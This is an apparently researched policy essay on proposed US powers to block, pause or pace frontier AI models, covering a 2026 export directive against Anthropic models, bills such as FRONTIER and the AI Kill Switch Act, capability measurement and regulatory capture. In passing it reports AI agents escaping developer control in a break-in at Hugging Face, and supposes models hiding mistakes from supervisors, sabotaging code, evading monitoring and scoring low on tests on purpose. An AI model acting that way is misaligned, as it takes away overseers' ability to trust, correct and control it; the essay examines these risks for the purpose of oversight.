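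In its statement on the day of the directive, Anthropic supported letting the government block unsafe models through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It later began work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a scale that would rate jailbreaks by how much ability they add, how many kinds of attack they help with, and how easy they are to use and to discover. By 18 June the company and the White House were reportedly also drafting a framework for deciding when the government should intervene.

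On the public evidence, the directive did little for safety. The new filter was an improvement, but a small one if anyone could get the same help from other models. Security teams also lost tools they were using to find flaws before criminals did. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, by a longstanding supporter of AI oversight, argues that the government used the fastest and least accountable tool available. IAPP quotes critics who thought the action took the best models away from defenders without any real risk to justify it.

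The government may have had better reasons than it gave. Tech Policy Press mentions a report, based on a single source, that officials were also worried about a China-linked group getting access to Mythos. Anthropic says nobody raised this with the company. Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, accepts that the directive may have reflected a legitimate security concern but rejects the idea that Washington was deliberately cutting off its allies. Some allies still concluded that they could be cut off. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, warned that a country that relies on others for technology can be "unplugged overnight", according to Just Security.

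### The proposed powers

The table compares the June directive with three proposals: the July text of the FRONTIER Act, Anthropic's draft bill of October 2026 and the AI Kill Switch Act. The July text of the FRONTIER Act has two kinds of emergency order.

| Power | Trigger | Who decides | Duration | What the government must show | How a developer can contest it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June directive | Security risk under export law | Commerce Department | Until Commerce lifts it | Nothing at a hearing | In court, on narrow grounds |
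| FRONTIER provisional order | Imminent catastrophic risk, on a preliminary view | Commerce Secretary | Up to 45 days | "Adequate evidence", if the developer requests a hearing | Hearing within Commerce |
| FRONTIER final order | Imminent catastrophic risk | Commerce Secretary | 90 days, renewable | Facts and reasons in writing | Federal court |
| Anthropic's draft | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Federal judge | Unclear | A detailed case, with no deference from the judge | In court |
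| AI Kill Switch Act | Emergencies such as loss of control | Homeland Security Secretary | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

The SAFE AI Act would also let the government block dangerous models. Whatever appeals the final text allows, officials would know more when they gave an order, because government evaluators would already be working inside the company. In June, evaluators with that access could have tried Amazon's technique on Fable and on older models before anyone wrote a letter. The blocking power would be subject to the bill's 18-month delay unless Congress exempted it.

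### The FRONTIER Act's clock

Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Export controls couldn't impose all of these restrictions. The June directive did not cover American employees using the models inside Anthropic, so it would have been little help against a model that was escaping its developer's control.

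The secretary could also issue an order much narrower than a shutdown, restricting a model for certain users or purposes, or until the developer added a particular safeguard. In June, such an order could have stopped Fable from helping users find software flaws while leaving it available for everything else.

The secretary could act on any information, but the bill's most formal route starts with a referral from an IVO. The table shows a case in which everyone uses the full time allowed.

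| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The IVO determines that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk |
| 3 | The IVO refers the case, and the secretary issues a provisional order the same day |
| 6 | Congress receives a copy by this date |
| 13 | Last day for the developer to request a hearing |
| 43 | Last day for the secretary to decide, if the request came on day 13 |
| 48 | The provisional order lapses |
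| 138 | A final order issued on day 48 lapses, unless the secretary renews it |

The provisional order could end earlier. If the developer requested a hearing on day 3, the secretary would have to decide by day 33, and the order would lapse no more than seven days later. The secretary could replace the provisional order with a final order after deciding the case, or after day 13 if the developer had not requested a hearing. Each renewal of a final order would last up to 90 days and require a new finding based on the facts at the time.

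These deadlines put pressure on officials. The secretary can issue a final order only while the provisional one is in force, so day 48 leaves no room for delay. If the provisional order lapsed first, the secretary couldn't issue another against the same activity unless the facts had materially changed. A department that spent seven weeks arguing over the evidence might have to let a dangerous model return.

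The developer would normally receive notice and a chance to fix the problem before a provisional order. The secretary could skip this step if the danger was too urgent, but would have to explain why in writing. The developer could apply at any time to have the order lifted, and would get an answer within 14 days.

Before issuing a final order, the secretary must prepare a technical assessment using any relevant methods the secretary has already published. A secretary who had published none would not have to prepare an assessment, which gives the secretary a reason not to publish any. Congress could fix this by requiring Commerce to publish its methods in advance, perhaps starting with a jailbreak scale like the one Anthropic and its partners are drafting.

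### Defying an order

A developer that violated a FRONTIER Act order could owe up to $10 million per violation for each day the violation continued, or up to $100 million for ten days of a single violation. A developer with $8 billion in annual revenue takes in $100 million in less than five days, so the fine alone might not deter a company making a lot of money from the model.

The attorney general could also ask a federal court to enforce the order, and the judge would have to do so if given proof that the developer had violated it or was about to. Anyone who wilfully broke an order, or directed someone else to, could get up to ten years in prison. Wilful violations of export controls already carry up to 20 years, which helps explain why Anthropic complied with the June directive within hours while disputing its basis.

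The order would also bind the developer's affiliates and anyone else who knew about it and helped the developer break it. A cloud company that kept running the model for the developer could be liable. Unless the order provided otherwise, it would cover modified or renamed versions of the model, as well as any later model trained largely on the original model's answers.

### Anthropic's October draft

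Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote two days before the June directive that the government should be able to "block or deter" the release of a model that posed unacceptable risks in light of an outside assessment. Under that wording, officials could prohibit a release, or the law could deter a company by making the release expensive, for example through fines.

The draft bill that Politico obtained in October sets stricter conditions. According to Bot Mutiny, the risk would have to be imminent and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. FRONTIER's list also includes chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. "Imminent" is a much higher standard than Amodei's "unacceptable", although Anthropic says the draft reflects its June framework.

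Outside evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent danger to Commerce, as under FRONTIER, but the period would start only when they had finished their whole assessment. Commerce would then need a court order to stop the model. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026) specifies that a judge in Washington would decide whether to grant the order.

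According to Hashim, the judge would give no deference to Commerce or the evaluators, so officials would have to prove their case. The judge would also have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, who worked on California's SB 1047 and is now at the advocacy group Encode, objected that the draft did not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available. A sensible judge would probably do so anyway, since Commerce's case would be about that harm, but an instruction to consider only the harm of an order could influence a close decision. Congress could add a sentence telling the judge to consider both.

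Calvin's other objection is harder to answer. Unlike FRONTIER, the draft would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, so a state could not do so if Commerce failed to act. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Anthropic's head of federal affairs admitted the preemption language was "not precise enough" and that the company promised to revise it.

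Zvi Mowshowitz suggested, as an explanation for the draft, that Anthropic feared the government enforcing rules against Anthropic more than it feared the government being unable to enforce them against everyone. The company had good reason for that fear after the events of June and its dispute with the Pentagon. The draft would protect Anthropic from another sudden directive, but it would also protect a developer that had ignored a serious danger.

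### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, the same day as the FRONTIER Act. The bill would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down. The Homeland Security Secretary could order a developer to take any of these steps after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, according to *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026).

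Under the bipartisan bill, a developer without a working kill switch could owe up to $2 million a day. One that ignored a shutdown order could owe up to $20 million a day, twice FRONTIER's maximum for a single violation. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that CISA would decide which companies, models and security incidents the law covered. Until CISA finished its rules, developers wouldn't know exactly what could lead to a shutdown.

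The duty to build a kill switch would be useful even if nobody ever ordered a shutdown. A developer may have thousands of copies of an agent running in several data centres, some with access to other companies' systems. Turning them all off quickly requires preparation. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* warns that emergency proposals from California and Congress could leave companies relying on controls that nobody has tested. Regular drills would reveal faults in those controls.

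### Is the trigger too high?

Critics of a high trigger worry that officials would have to wait until it was too late. If criminals used a model in 400 attacks on hospitals, each causing $5 million in damage, the total would be $2 billion, but FRONTIER counts only damage from a single incident. The secretary could not issue an emergency order unless officials could show that one attack might cause a catastrophe. The Hugging Face hack in July was a clear loss of control, which the Kill Switch Act lists as an emergency, but under FRONTIER officials would have had to show that the same models could foreseeably cause a far worse incident.

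FRONTIER's threshold for an order is lower than it looks. The bill requires a "foreseeable and material risk" of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage, but the harm need not be likely. A 1 per cent chance of killing thousands of people might well be material. The bill also defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending", so the risk arguably only has to exist now, even if any catastrophe is months away. This reading could let a cautious secretary act early, but also let a hostile one act on thin evidence.

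The June case would not have met this standard on the facts Anthropic described. By its account, other public models gave the same help, and for weapons FRONTIER counts only assistance that "is not publicly available". Sacks said the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work. That is closer to the trigger, but the government would still have had to link the jailbreak to a billion-dollar attack or more than 50 casualties. The trigger would thus have prevented a doubtful final order, which was presumably its purpose.

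A more dangerous jailbreak would have been a better test. If Amazon had found a method that unlocked all of the model's hacking abilities, the Commerce Secretary could have issued a provisional order under FRONTIER that evening. Under Anthropic's draft, officials would first have had to persuade a judge. Judges can hear urgent cases within about a day, so the delay might have been tolerable. The evidence would have been a bigger problem, because verbal reports like those Anthropic received in June would probably not have convinced a judge who owed officials no deference.

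### Is the power too easy to abuse?

The June case better supports the opposite worry. CEPA points out that the American and British governments had both reviewed Fable before its release, yet the American government moved against it within 24 hours of a corporate complaint. The R Street Institute asks whether the government can now switch off an American model whenever anyone reports a weakness in it. The administration also reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. Rozenshtein notes that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the directive as proof that the Pentagon had been right to cut ties with Anthropic.

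FRONTIER would have improved the process. Officials would have had to describe the danger, list the conditions for ending the order and send Congress a copy within three days. If Anthropic had requested a hearing, it would have seen all the information behind the order. The secretary would have struggled to justify skipping the notice period, because by Sacks's account officials had already had time to ask the company for a fix.

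But FRONTIER might not have restored the models any sooner. The June controls lasted 18 days, while a provisional order can last 45. Even if Anthropic had requested a hearing on 12 June, the secretary could have waited until 12 July to decide, 12 days after the real controls ended. The secretary would also have chosen the hearing officer.

The bill bars judges from reviewing a provisional order until the secretary issues a final one, so ordinarily no court could have intervened during that time. A secretary could therefore shut down a model for several weeks, let the order lapse and never have to defend it in court. The bill makes an exception for claims that the law, or the secretary's authority under it, is unconstitutional. It's less clear whether the exception covers a company that accepts the law as constitutional but argues that officials used it to punish the company's political views,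 though courts are generally reluctant to read a statute as blocking constitutional claims.

Congress could close this gap without weakening the emergency power. A judge could review each provisional order within a week or two while the order stayed in force. The bill could also require the secretary to publish provisional orders, with redactions, as it already does for final ones. The public learned the full terms of the June directive only because Bloomberg published the letter four days later.

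A federal court in Washington could overturn the secretary's final order if it was arbitrary or unlawful. That standard gives officials considerable discretion on technical questions, but judges can ask why an agency treated similar companies differently. Anthropic could have pointed to the other models that reproduced Amazon's findings.

FRONTIER's ban on using other laws against imminent catastrophic risks might not have covered the June directive, because Commerce justified the directive as a way to keep technology from foreign military intelligence. A future secretary could give the same reason. The developer could sue, but it would have to convince the court that catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the secretary's real motive. Congress could prevent this dispute by specifying when, if ever, officials may use export controls against a model that stays on its developer's servers.

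### Why an order cannot recall published weights

The June directive took effect quickly because Fable and Mythos ran on servers that Anthropic or its cloud partners controlled. Customers never had copies of the models, so Anthropic could cut off every customer's access within hours.

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up the ability to shut the model off, because a downloaded copy can run without contacting the developer. An order could require the developer to remove the weights from its website, stop issuing updates and stop using the model. It would not affect copies that others had already downloaded or stolen.

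An order under FRONTIER covers altered versions of a model's weights, but it binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly work with them. It wouldn't bind someone unconnected to them who had already downloaded the model and removed its safeguards. Even if Congress extended the law to such people, officials would have to find every copy, including those abroad.

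An order covering an open-weight model is therefore fully effective only if it comes before publication, and under FRONTIER officials might not have enough warning to issue one in time. The developer's report on a new model could arrive on the day the weights go online, and a developer below the top tier might have no IVO to warn officials earlier. The MONITOR Act would avoid this by requiring approval before release.

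A strict version of the Kill Switch Act's shutdown duty would amount to a ban on publishing the weights of any covered model, because a developer can't shut down copies it doesn't control. CISA could exempt open-weight models, but the law would then not cover the models that are hardest to stop. Alternatively, CISA could require only that developers be able to shut down their own copies, which would help with an accident during testing but not with misuse by outsiders.

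After a model's files are published, officials could still ask download sites to remove them. That would slow casual users, but not a criminal group that had already saved a copy.

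## Limits on training, internal use and the pace of development

A model can do harm even if its developer never releases it. A thief who copies its weights during testing has the model months before the public does. An agent can also escape its developer's control during a test, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face in July. A law that required checks on models only at release would not have prevented that break-in.

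Developers also use unreleased models to build the next ones. Suppose a developer finishes a model in January, starts using it for research that week and plans to sell it in April. If an April review finds that the model hides mistakes from its supervisors, officials can block the sale, but the model will already have spent three months writing code and training data for its successor. People in the field call this recursive self-improvement, especially when humans are little involved. In June 2026, Anthropic warned that AI's ability to complete tasks on its own was doubling roughly every four months, and asked the major developers to consider a coordinated, verifiable pause, Dawn reported.

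### Powers over the earlier stages

The July FRONTIER Act would affect development only through temporary emergency orders. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would have officials measure AI self-improvement without limiting it. Representative Pat Harrigan, who co-leads that bill, wants the government to understand self-improvement "before the technology outruns our ability to measure it", according to the Office of Representative Whitesides.

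Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the first bill to address the pace of AI development directly. It would let CAISI require developers to "specify" and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow or on what goes into building them. Such limits might cover how much each new model improves on the last, or how much computing power a company uses to improve its models.

The bill lets CAISI impose such limits, but a CAISI that is cautious or friendly to developers could choose not to. The wording also seems to have developers specify the bounds themselves. If CAISI couldn't reject a bound as too loose, a company could choose one it never expected to reach.

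CAISI could also require developers to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight", which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. The burden on developers would depend largely on the level specified. Requiring a named person to approve every large training run would be inexpensive and easy to check, but requiring people to review every change their agents make to training code would be much more demanding. If agents made 20,000 changes a day and one engineer could properly review 100, the company would need 200 reviewers. Without the word "meaningful", a company could comply by having ten people approve all the changes without properly reviewing them.

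The bill's 18-month delay is particularly unsuitable for a power meant to deal with accelerating AI development, though emergency halting orders would be available almost immediately.

Dario Amodei's plan, published on 30 November 2026, is an outline for legislation rather than a bill. It would require companies to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. The government could block training, internal use or release if it posed an unacceptable risk to the public. A defined administrative process would be meant to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. The plan goes well beyond the draft bill Anthropic had been showing to Congress in October, which required an imminent danger and a judge's agreement.

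Amodei also proposes what he calls a speed limit. A developer that finished a model with significantly greater capabilities would have to wait before using it to improve the capabilities of future frontier models. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified agency could lengthen it substantially. Amodei is trying to draw a line within a wide range of activities. At one end, companies have used AI for years to speed up calculations on their chips and to write code that filters data, which he considers unremarkable. At the other end, he thinks it would be dangerous for any company to let a model build its successor, which would build another, without any person understanding the process.

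A waiting period avoids having to decide exactly where along this range the danger begins, because it would delay every use of the new model to improve future capabilities, however routine. In the meantime, the developer could apparently still test the model, use it for safety research or sell it. But a rival could then buy access and use the model in its own research, so the law would have to bind every frontier developer, not only the one that trained the model.

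Senator Sanders's bill, which would also create a new department, goes furthest because it would permanently ban artificial superintelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). The term usually means AI that is far better than people at nearly everything. A ban on possessing such a system would come too late if the first one had already escaped, so officials would have to stop training at some lower level of ability. Enforcing the ban would therefore raise the same problem as enforcing a limit on growth, since someone would have to measure how capable a model was and predict how capable the next one would be.

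### Can an agency measure the pace?

One possible basis for a limit is pretraining loss, which measures a model's error in predicting text at the end of the first stage of training. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5 and suggested that developers adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. A company would promise not to cross a limit until it had reached a particular milestone in its ability to understand and monitor its models. Kaplan responded with Anthropic's loss curve and an assessment of the idea.

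Loss is useful to a regulator because developers already record it and it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. It can also reveal a change of pace. If a law limited each year's fall in a developer's loss to that developer's past yearly average, a developer whose loss began to fall seven times faster would reach the limit in about seven weeks.

But a falling loss doesn't show how much more a finished model can do. Kaplan compares the losses of several OpenAI models with their scores on an index of overall capability:

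| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability index (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A rule against losses below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. The differences in capability came largely from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success.

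Kaplan also argues against relying on loss because developers can change the score by altering how they arrange training or format the test. He adds that a limit on loss would push them to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks could be the more dangerous way to make progress. Companies measure loss on their own private code, so outsiders can compare how steeply two companies' loss curves fall but not the scores themselves. An agency could partly solve that by testing every model on the same secret collection of text. It would have to keep the collection out of training data, and the test still wouldn't measure the gains from reinforcement learning.

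Kaplan would combine measures of a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. This is a better set, but each part is hard to measure. In the METR update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Once models pass nearly every task in a test, the test can no longer show how fast they are improving. Companies normally want high scores, but under a legal limit on growth, a company close to its limit would benefit from a low score and could get one by giving the model poor instructions or too little time.

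How much AI speeds up research inside a company may be the most important number and the hardest to establish. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking the share of research that AI performs, how well people oversee its agents, and how the company divides its computing among different kinds of work. These figures would be very useful to officials, but they don't measure the rate of progress. If AI does 80 per cent of the research tasks but the rest of the work has to wait for a few decisions that people still make, the work as a whole may not go much faster. METR found the evidence on this hard to interpret even with researchers working inside Anthropic.

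### Limiting computing instead

Computing is easier to measure than capability. An inspector can check from a data centre's records how many chips a training job used and for how long, even if nobody agrees on how capable the resulting model is. But a limit on all of a company's computing would also restrict its safety research and its service to customers. A limit only on computing used to improve capabilities would need a rule for which work counts.

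Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, propose a rule for deciding which activities count as capabilities work. They want a definition that would slow progress if officials restricted the activities it covered, that companies couldn't escape by relabelling their work, and that experts could apply without constant argument. Counting everything a company does would meet all three conditions, but they would exclude some safety research and product work. They would count doubtful cases as capabilities work and mostly ignore activities that use little computing power.

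Suppose a company is allowed to use 30 per cent of its computing for work on capabilities, and its engineers want to train a model to write better software. The company could call this product development because customers will use the result. But the model would also help its engineers build the next one, so under a strict definition the work should count toward the limit. Officials could enforce the rule only if evaluators inside the company could see what each large computing job was for.

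Better methods let a company get more from the same computing power every year, so a fixed limit on computing power would slow progress without capping it. But a limit covering all capabilities research would be harder to get around than a threshold for a single training run, because it would also restrict the experiments researchers use to find better methods.

I think an agency could enforce a waiting period or a computing limit within a year or two if it had evaluators with access to company logs. A numerical limit on the growth of capabilities is much further from being enforceable. An agency could use existing measures of capability to decide when a model needed a closer look, but a company facing a large fine for exceeding its growth limit by 5 per cent would have good grounds to dispute the measurement.

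### Rivals who would not be bound

American law would not slow developers in China. Amodei gives this as one reason for rejecting a general pause, arguing that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. The same concern applies to slowing development, because a long enough delay would erase any American lead. The best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, are only about half a year behind the frontier in cyber abilities, so a delay of years would be too long by that measure. The gap in AI research may be different.

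The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, has a partial reply. Its paper *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too. Chinese developers learn from American models by distillation, and they could also steal weights or methods. Weaker American models would give them less to copy or steal. This argument is persuasive for a developer that mainly follows the leaders, but less so for one that makes its own discoveries, because it could keep making them at full speed.

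The size of the problem therefore depends on how much time safety work needs. Amodei believes that companies can make the risks very small if they make the right choices, though Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. If a few extra months are enough, the United States may be able to take them and keep its lead. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks safety work would take many years of slower development. That is far longer than any American lead, so it would probably require an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and resume slowly only if negotiations failed.

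Amodei also wants to coordinate with China on safety while keeping export controls on advanced chips. The White House has taken steps toward an incident-reporting hotline with Beijing, but a hotline wouldn't let either country verify what the other is training. An American agency that had learned to check computing records and waiting periods at home would at least have methods to offer in a negotiation.

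### How much time a short wait would buy

Lifland's group has estimated the effect of the proposed law and, separately, of two voluntary steps by Anthropic. The company has promised not to use a new frontier model for capabilities research for the first 14 days after training it. It has also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The estimates are medians from a model with very wide uncertainty.

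| Measure | Status | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | Proposed law | About 2 months to full automation of AI research; 3.5 to 5 months to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| Wait of 14 days, if kept up throughout | Anthropic's voluntary experiment | About 2 weeks and 4 weeks to the same two points |
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Anthropic's own decision | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities |

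The six-week delay has so little effect in this model because Anthropic's research continues in the meantime. When pretraining starts in January, the company can use whatever its researchers have learned since November. Lifland thinks the estimate of two to three days is slightly too low. The estimate does not apply to Amodei's proposed law, which would delay new models repeatedly. The figures for the law are based on the generous assumption that the wait starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement.

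Even a repeated 75-day wait has a limited effect, partly because researchers can go on using the previous model in the meantime. If the new model would double their speed, they take 75 days to do what they could have done in about 38, so they lose about 37 days. They lose about a week if it would make them only 10 per cent faster, and about 68 days if it would make them ten times faster. The wait therefore slows a company only slightly while AI helps modestly, and most when a new model would greatly accelerate its research.

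In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) considers Anthropic's 14-day wait absurdly short. He compares the company to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85, when the only safe course is to stop. He optimistically assumes that Claude would go through six more generations between the start of rapid self-improvement and a critical level of ability, so the 14-day waits would add at most 12 weeks.

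Amodei describes the 14-day wait as a first small step, and Lifland, who wants a much longer one, still sees value in practising. A wait would also give evaluators time to find out whether a model deceives its users or sabotages code before it can pass those faults to its successor. For that, the law would need to start the waiting period when evaluators get full access rather than when the developer finishes training. Otherwise a company could spend most of the 60 days arguing about access details such as laptops and passwords.

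The law would also have to specify what happens if the tests go badly. Under Amodei's outline, the government could block further internal use, but Lifland expects these decisions to be contested because the science of assessing risk is so immature. He supports the power anyway, since the alternative is to let companies weigh the public's risks against their own profits. The agency's discretion to lengthen the wait also needs limits, because an official who kept extending it could impose the pause that Amodei opposes. Congress might require the agency to publish its reasons and make a new decision for each extension.

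## Capture by the supervised companies and barriers to new ones

An agency that dealt with the same five or ten companies every day might come to serve them instead of the public. Economists call this regulatory capture. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), define it as a policy outcome that results from industry influence and goes against the public interest. This definition excludes cases where a company persuades officials to drop a useless test or where officials make a bad decision that no company wanted.

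"Capture" can mean that regulation protects established companies from new competitors or, nearly the opposite, that an agency is too lenient with the companies it oversees, writing weak rules or failing to enforce them. In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that established companies often want regulation because it keeps competitors out. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, admitted no new major carriers between 1938 and 1978. Supporters of an AI supervisor mostly worry about weak rules, while David Sacks and other critics accuse the leading developers of trying to keep competitors out.

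### How developers could influence their supervisor

Supervising only a few companies makes capture easier because each has so much at stake. Suppose that weakening a rule would save five developers $100 million a year each, and that the added risk would cost the public $500 million a year, or about $1.50 per American. Each developer would pay for a team of lobbyists, but few people would write to Congress over $1.50. But the developers are rivals, and one that suspects officials of favouring a competitor has the money and knowledge to complain.

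Officials would depend on the companies for information. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out that policymakers who know they lack expertise turn to dominant technology companies, which have their own interests. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies like to argue about technical details because they can produce more data than anyone else. The measurements may also come from industry. Under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI would develop its measures of AI self-improvement with developers, using figures they supply. Khan warns that whoever defines such a benchmark decides what counts as dangerous, so even a neutral law could end up applying the industry's standards.

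The agency would also need to hire people from the companies it supervises. Khan considers movement between developers and the agency "close to unavoidable", because few people outside the leading developers know how to evaluate a frontier model. An official who has just left a developer may have the same ties to it as a private evaluator would, and one who hopes to work for a developer may avoid offending it.

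Daily contact with a company can change officials' outlook even if they don't want a job there. In 2009 the New York Federal Reserve asked David Beim, a finance professor, to review its supervision of banks before the financial crisis. Staff told him that supervisors deferred to the banks and avoided confronting them, and one described seeing capture begin within three weeks of starting work. AI evaluators would face similar pressure, particularly if they shared an office and socialized with the engineers whose work they were checking.

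Developers could influence the agency without lobbying its staff. One that failed to persuade an examiner could turn to Congress, which would set the agency's powers and budget, or to the White House, which could replace its leaders.

Companies can also draft the rules. California now requires safety frameworks of the kind that Anthropic and others first wrote voluntarily. This may be harmless, since the companies had practical experience and legislators needed somewhere to start. Anthropic's October draft bill is more worrying because, according to Hashim, it would never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. In *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) thinks Trump is foolish to reject regulation but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.

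### What the evidence shows

Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024, mostly with American policy experts, including congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks. They did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. The interviewer showed each expert a table of ways companies influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

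| Channel of influence | Interviews, of 17 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 | Arguing that regulation would lose a race with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings and dinners |
| Influence on academia | 10 | Funding university laboratories |
| Managing information | 9 | Withholding details of training data |
| Status | 7 | Officials deferring to admired executives |
| Influence on the media | 7 | Paying for sponsored articles |

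Most of the experts didn't think industry had already captured American AI policy. They worried mainly about weak regulation or none, and only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors. One of the three said AI companies weren't yet trying to create regulatory barriers because they hadn't turned their products into successful businesses. Another thought such barriers made little difference when a training run cost a billion dollars.

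Both reasons are weaker now. OpenAI and Anthropic are each worth close to $1 trillion, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). Most of Anthropic's 2026 models needed less than about $140 million of rented computing. A frontier company still needs far more than that for staff and experiments, but a single competitive training run no longer has to cost a billion dollars.

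Birhane, Angius and colleagues, in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), found 249 instances of 27 capture tactics in 100 news articles. The most common kinds were attempts to shape public debate, and disputed readings or violations of existing laws. They call capture an emergency but say their study doesn't measure how much of it occurs. The count also depends on what journalists choose to report.

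*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,664 public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information related to AI. Business comments cited less evidence than others of the same length, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. This suggests that companies were not using public comments to overwhelm officials with technical material. However, the study didn't cover private meetings, where a company can show officials unpublished test results that nobody else can check.

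OpenAI nearly doubled its spending on federal lobbying to $2.22 million in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic nearly tripled its own to $3.53 million, according to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, which cites the Financial Times. Google and Microsoft spent more, about $6.5 million and $5 million, but their spending was roughly the same as in earlier years. *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic was spending more than Nvidia by the second quarter.

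OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on lobbying in the third quarter, 61 per cent more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). At that rate, they would spend about $30 million a year, at least twice CAISI's budget. Meta spent $5.9 million that quarter, the most of any big technology company, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

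Election spending is much larger. Campaign Legal Center counts over $180 million that AI developers, investors and executives gave to industry-affiliated political groups before the 2026 midterms. Yet these groups did poorly in those elections, so spending is a bad measure of success. The totals also don't show what the companies wanted, because companies lobby about data centres as well as model safety, and POGO notes that some favour more oversight.

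The companies are recruiting officials from both US parties. *美国AI巨头打响华盛顿关系战* (2026), an October article by the Chinese financial news service 财联社, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were hiring Trump administration officials for senior jobs, and that Anthropic had appointed at least two former officials in 2026, one of them to its board. *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (Beaty, 2026), from the watchdog group the Revolving Door Project, lists Democrats who have made similar moves. The group's *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (Dardari, 2026) argues that such hires help companies obtain lax regulation and government contracts. Start-ups do this too. An expert told Wei and colleagues that Cédric O, a former French minister, co-founded the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for an exemption from EU rules that would have covered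 the company.

This evidence shows that developers are trying hard to influence policymakers and have good access to them, but not how an agency that doesn't exist would treat the companies it supervised. Wei and colleagues don't predict what would happen once regulation began. Their experts said relatively little about enforcement, probably because no government was yet enforcing rules for general-purpose models, and none of them thought companies were trying to shape the structure of a regulator. By June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had both published detailed plans for a regulator.

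### The charge that licensing keeps out rivals

At the May 2023 hearing where Altman proposed a licensing agency, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who testified beside him, warned that regulation could fail to make AI safer while burdening small companies so heavily that only large ones survived. Altman said the rules shouldn't hold back small companies or open-source developers. That October, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman and the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic of attempting regulatory capture. Andreessen Horowitz made similar complaints.

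Wei and colleagues question how sincere such accusations are when the accuser stands to gain. Meta was publishing its models' weights at the time, which a licensing agency might have stopped, and Andreessen Horowitz invests in start-ups. The two firms' interests are a reason to check their argument carefully, but they don't make it wrong.

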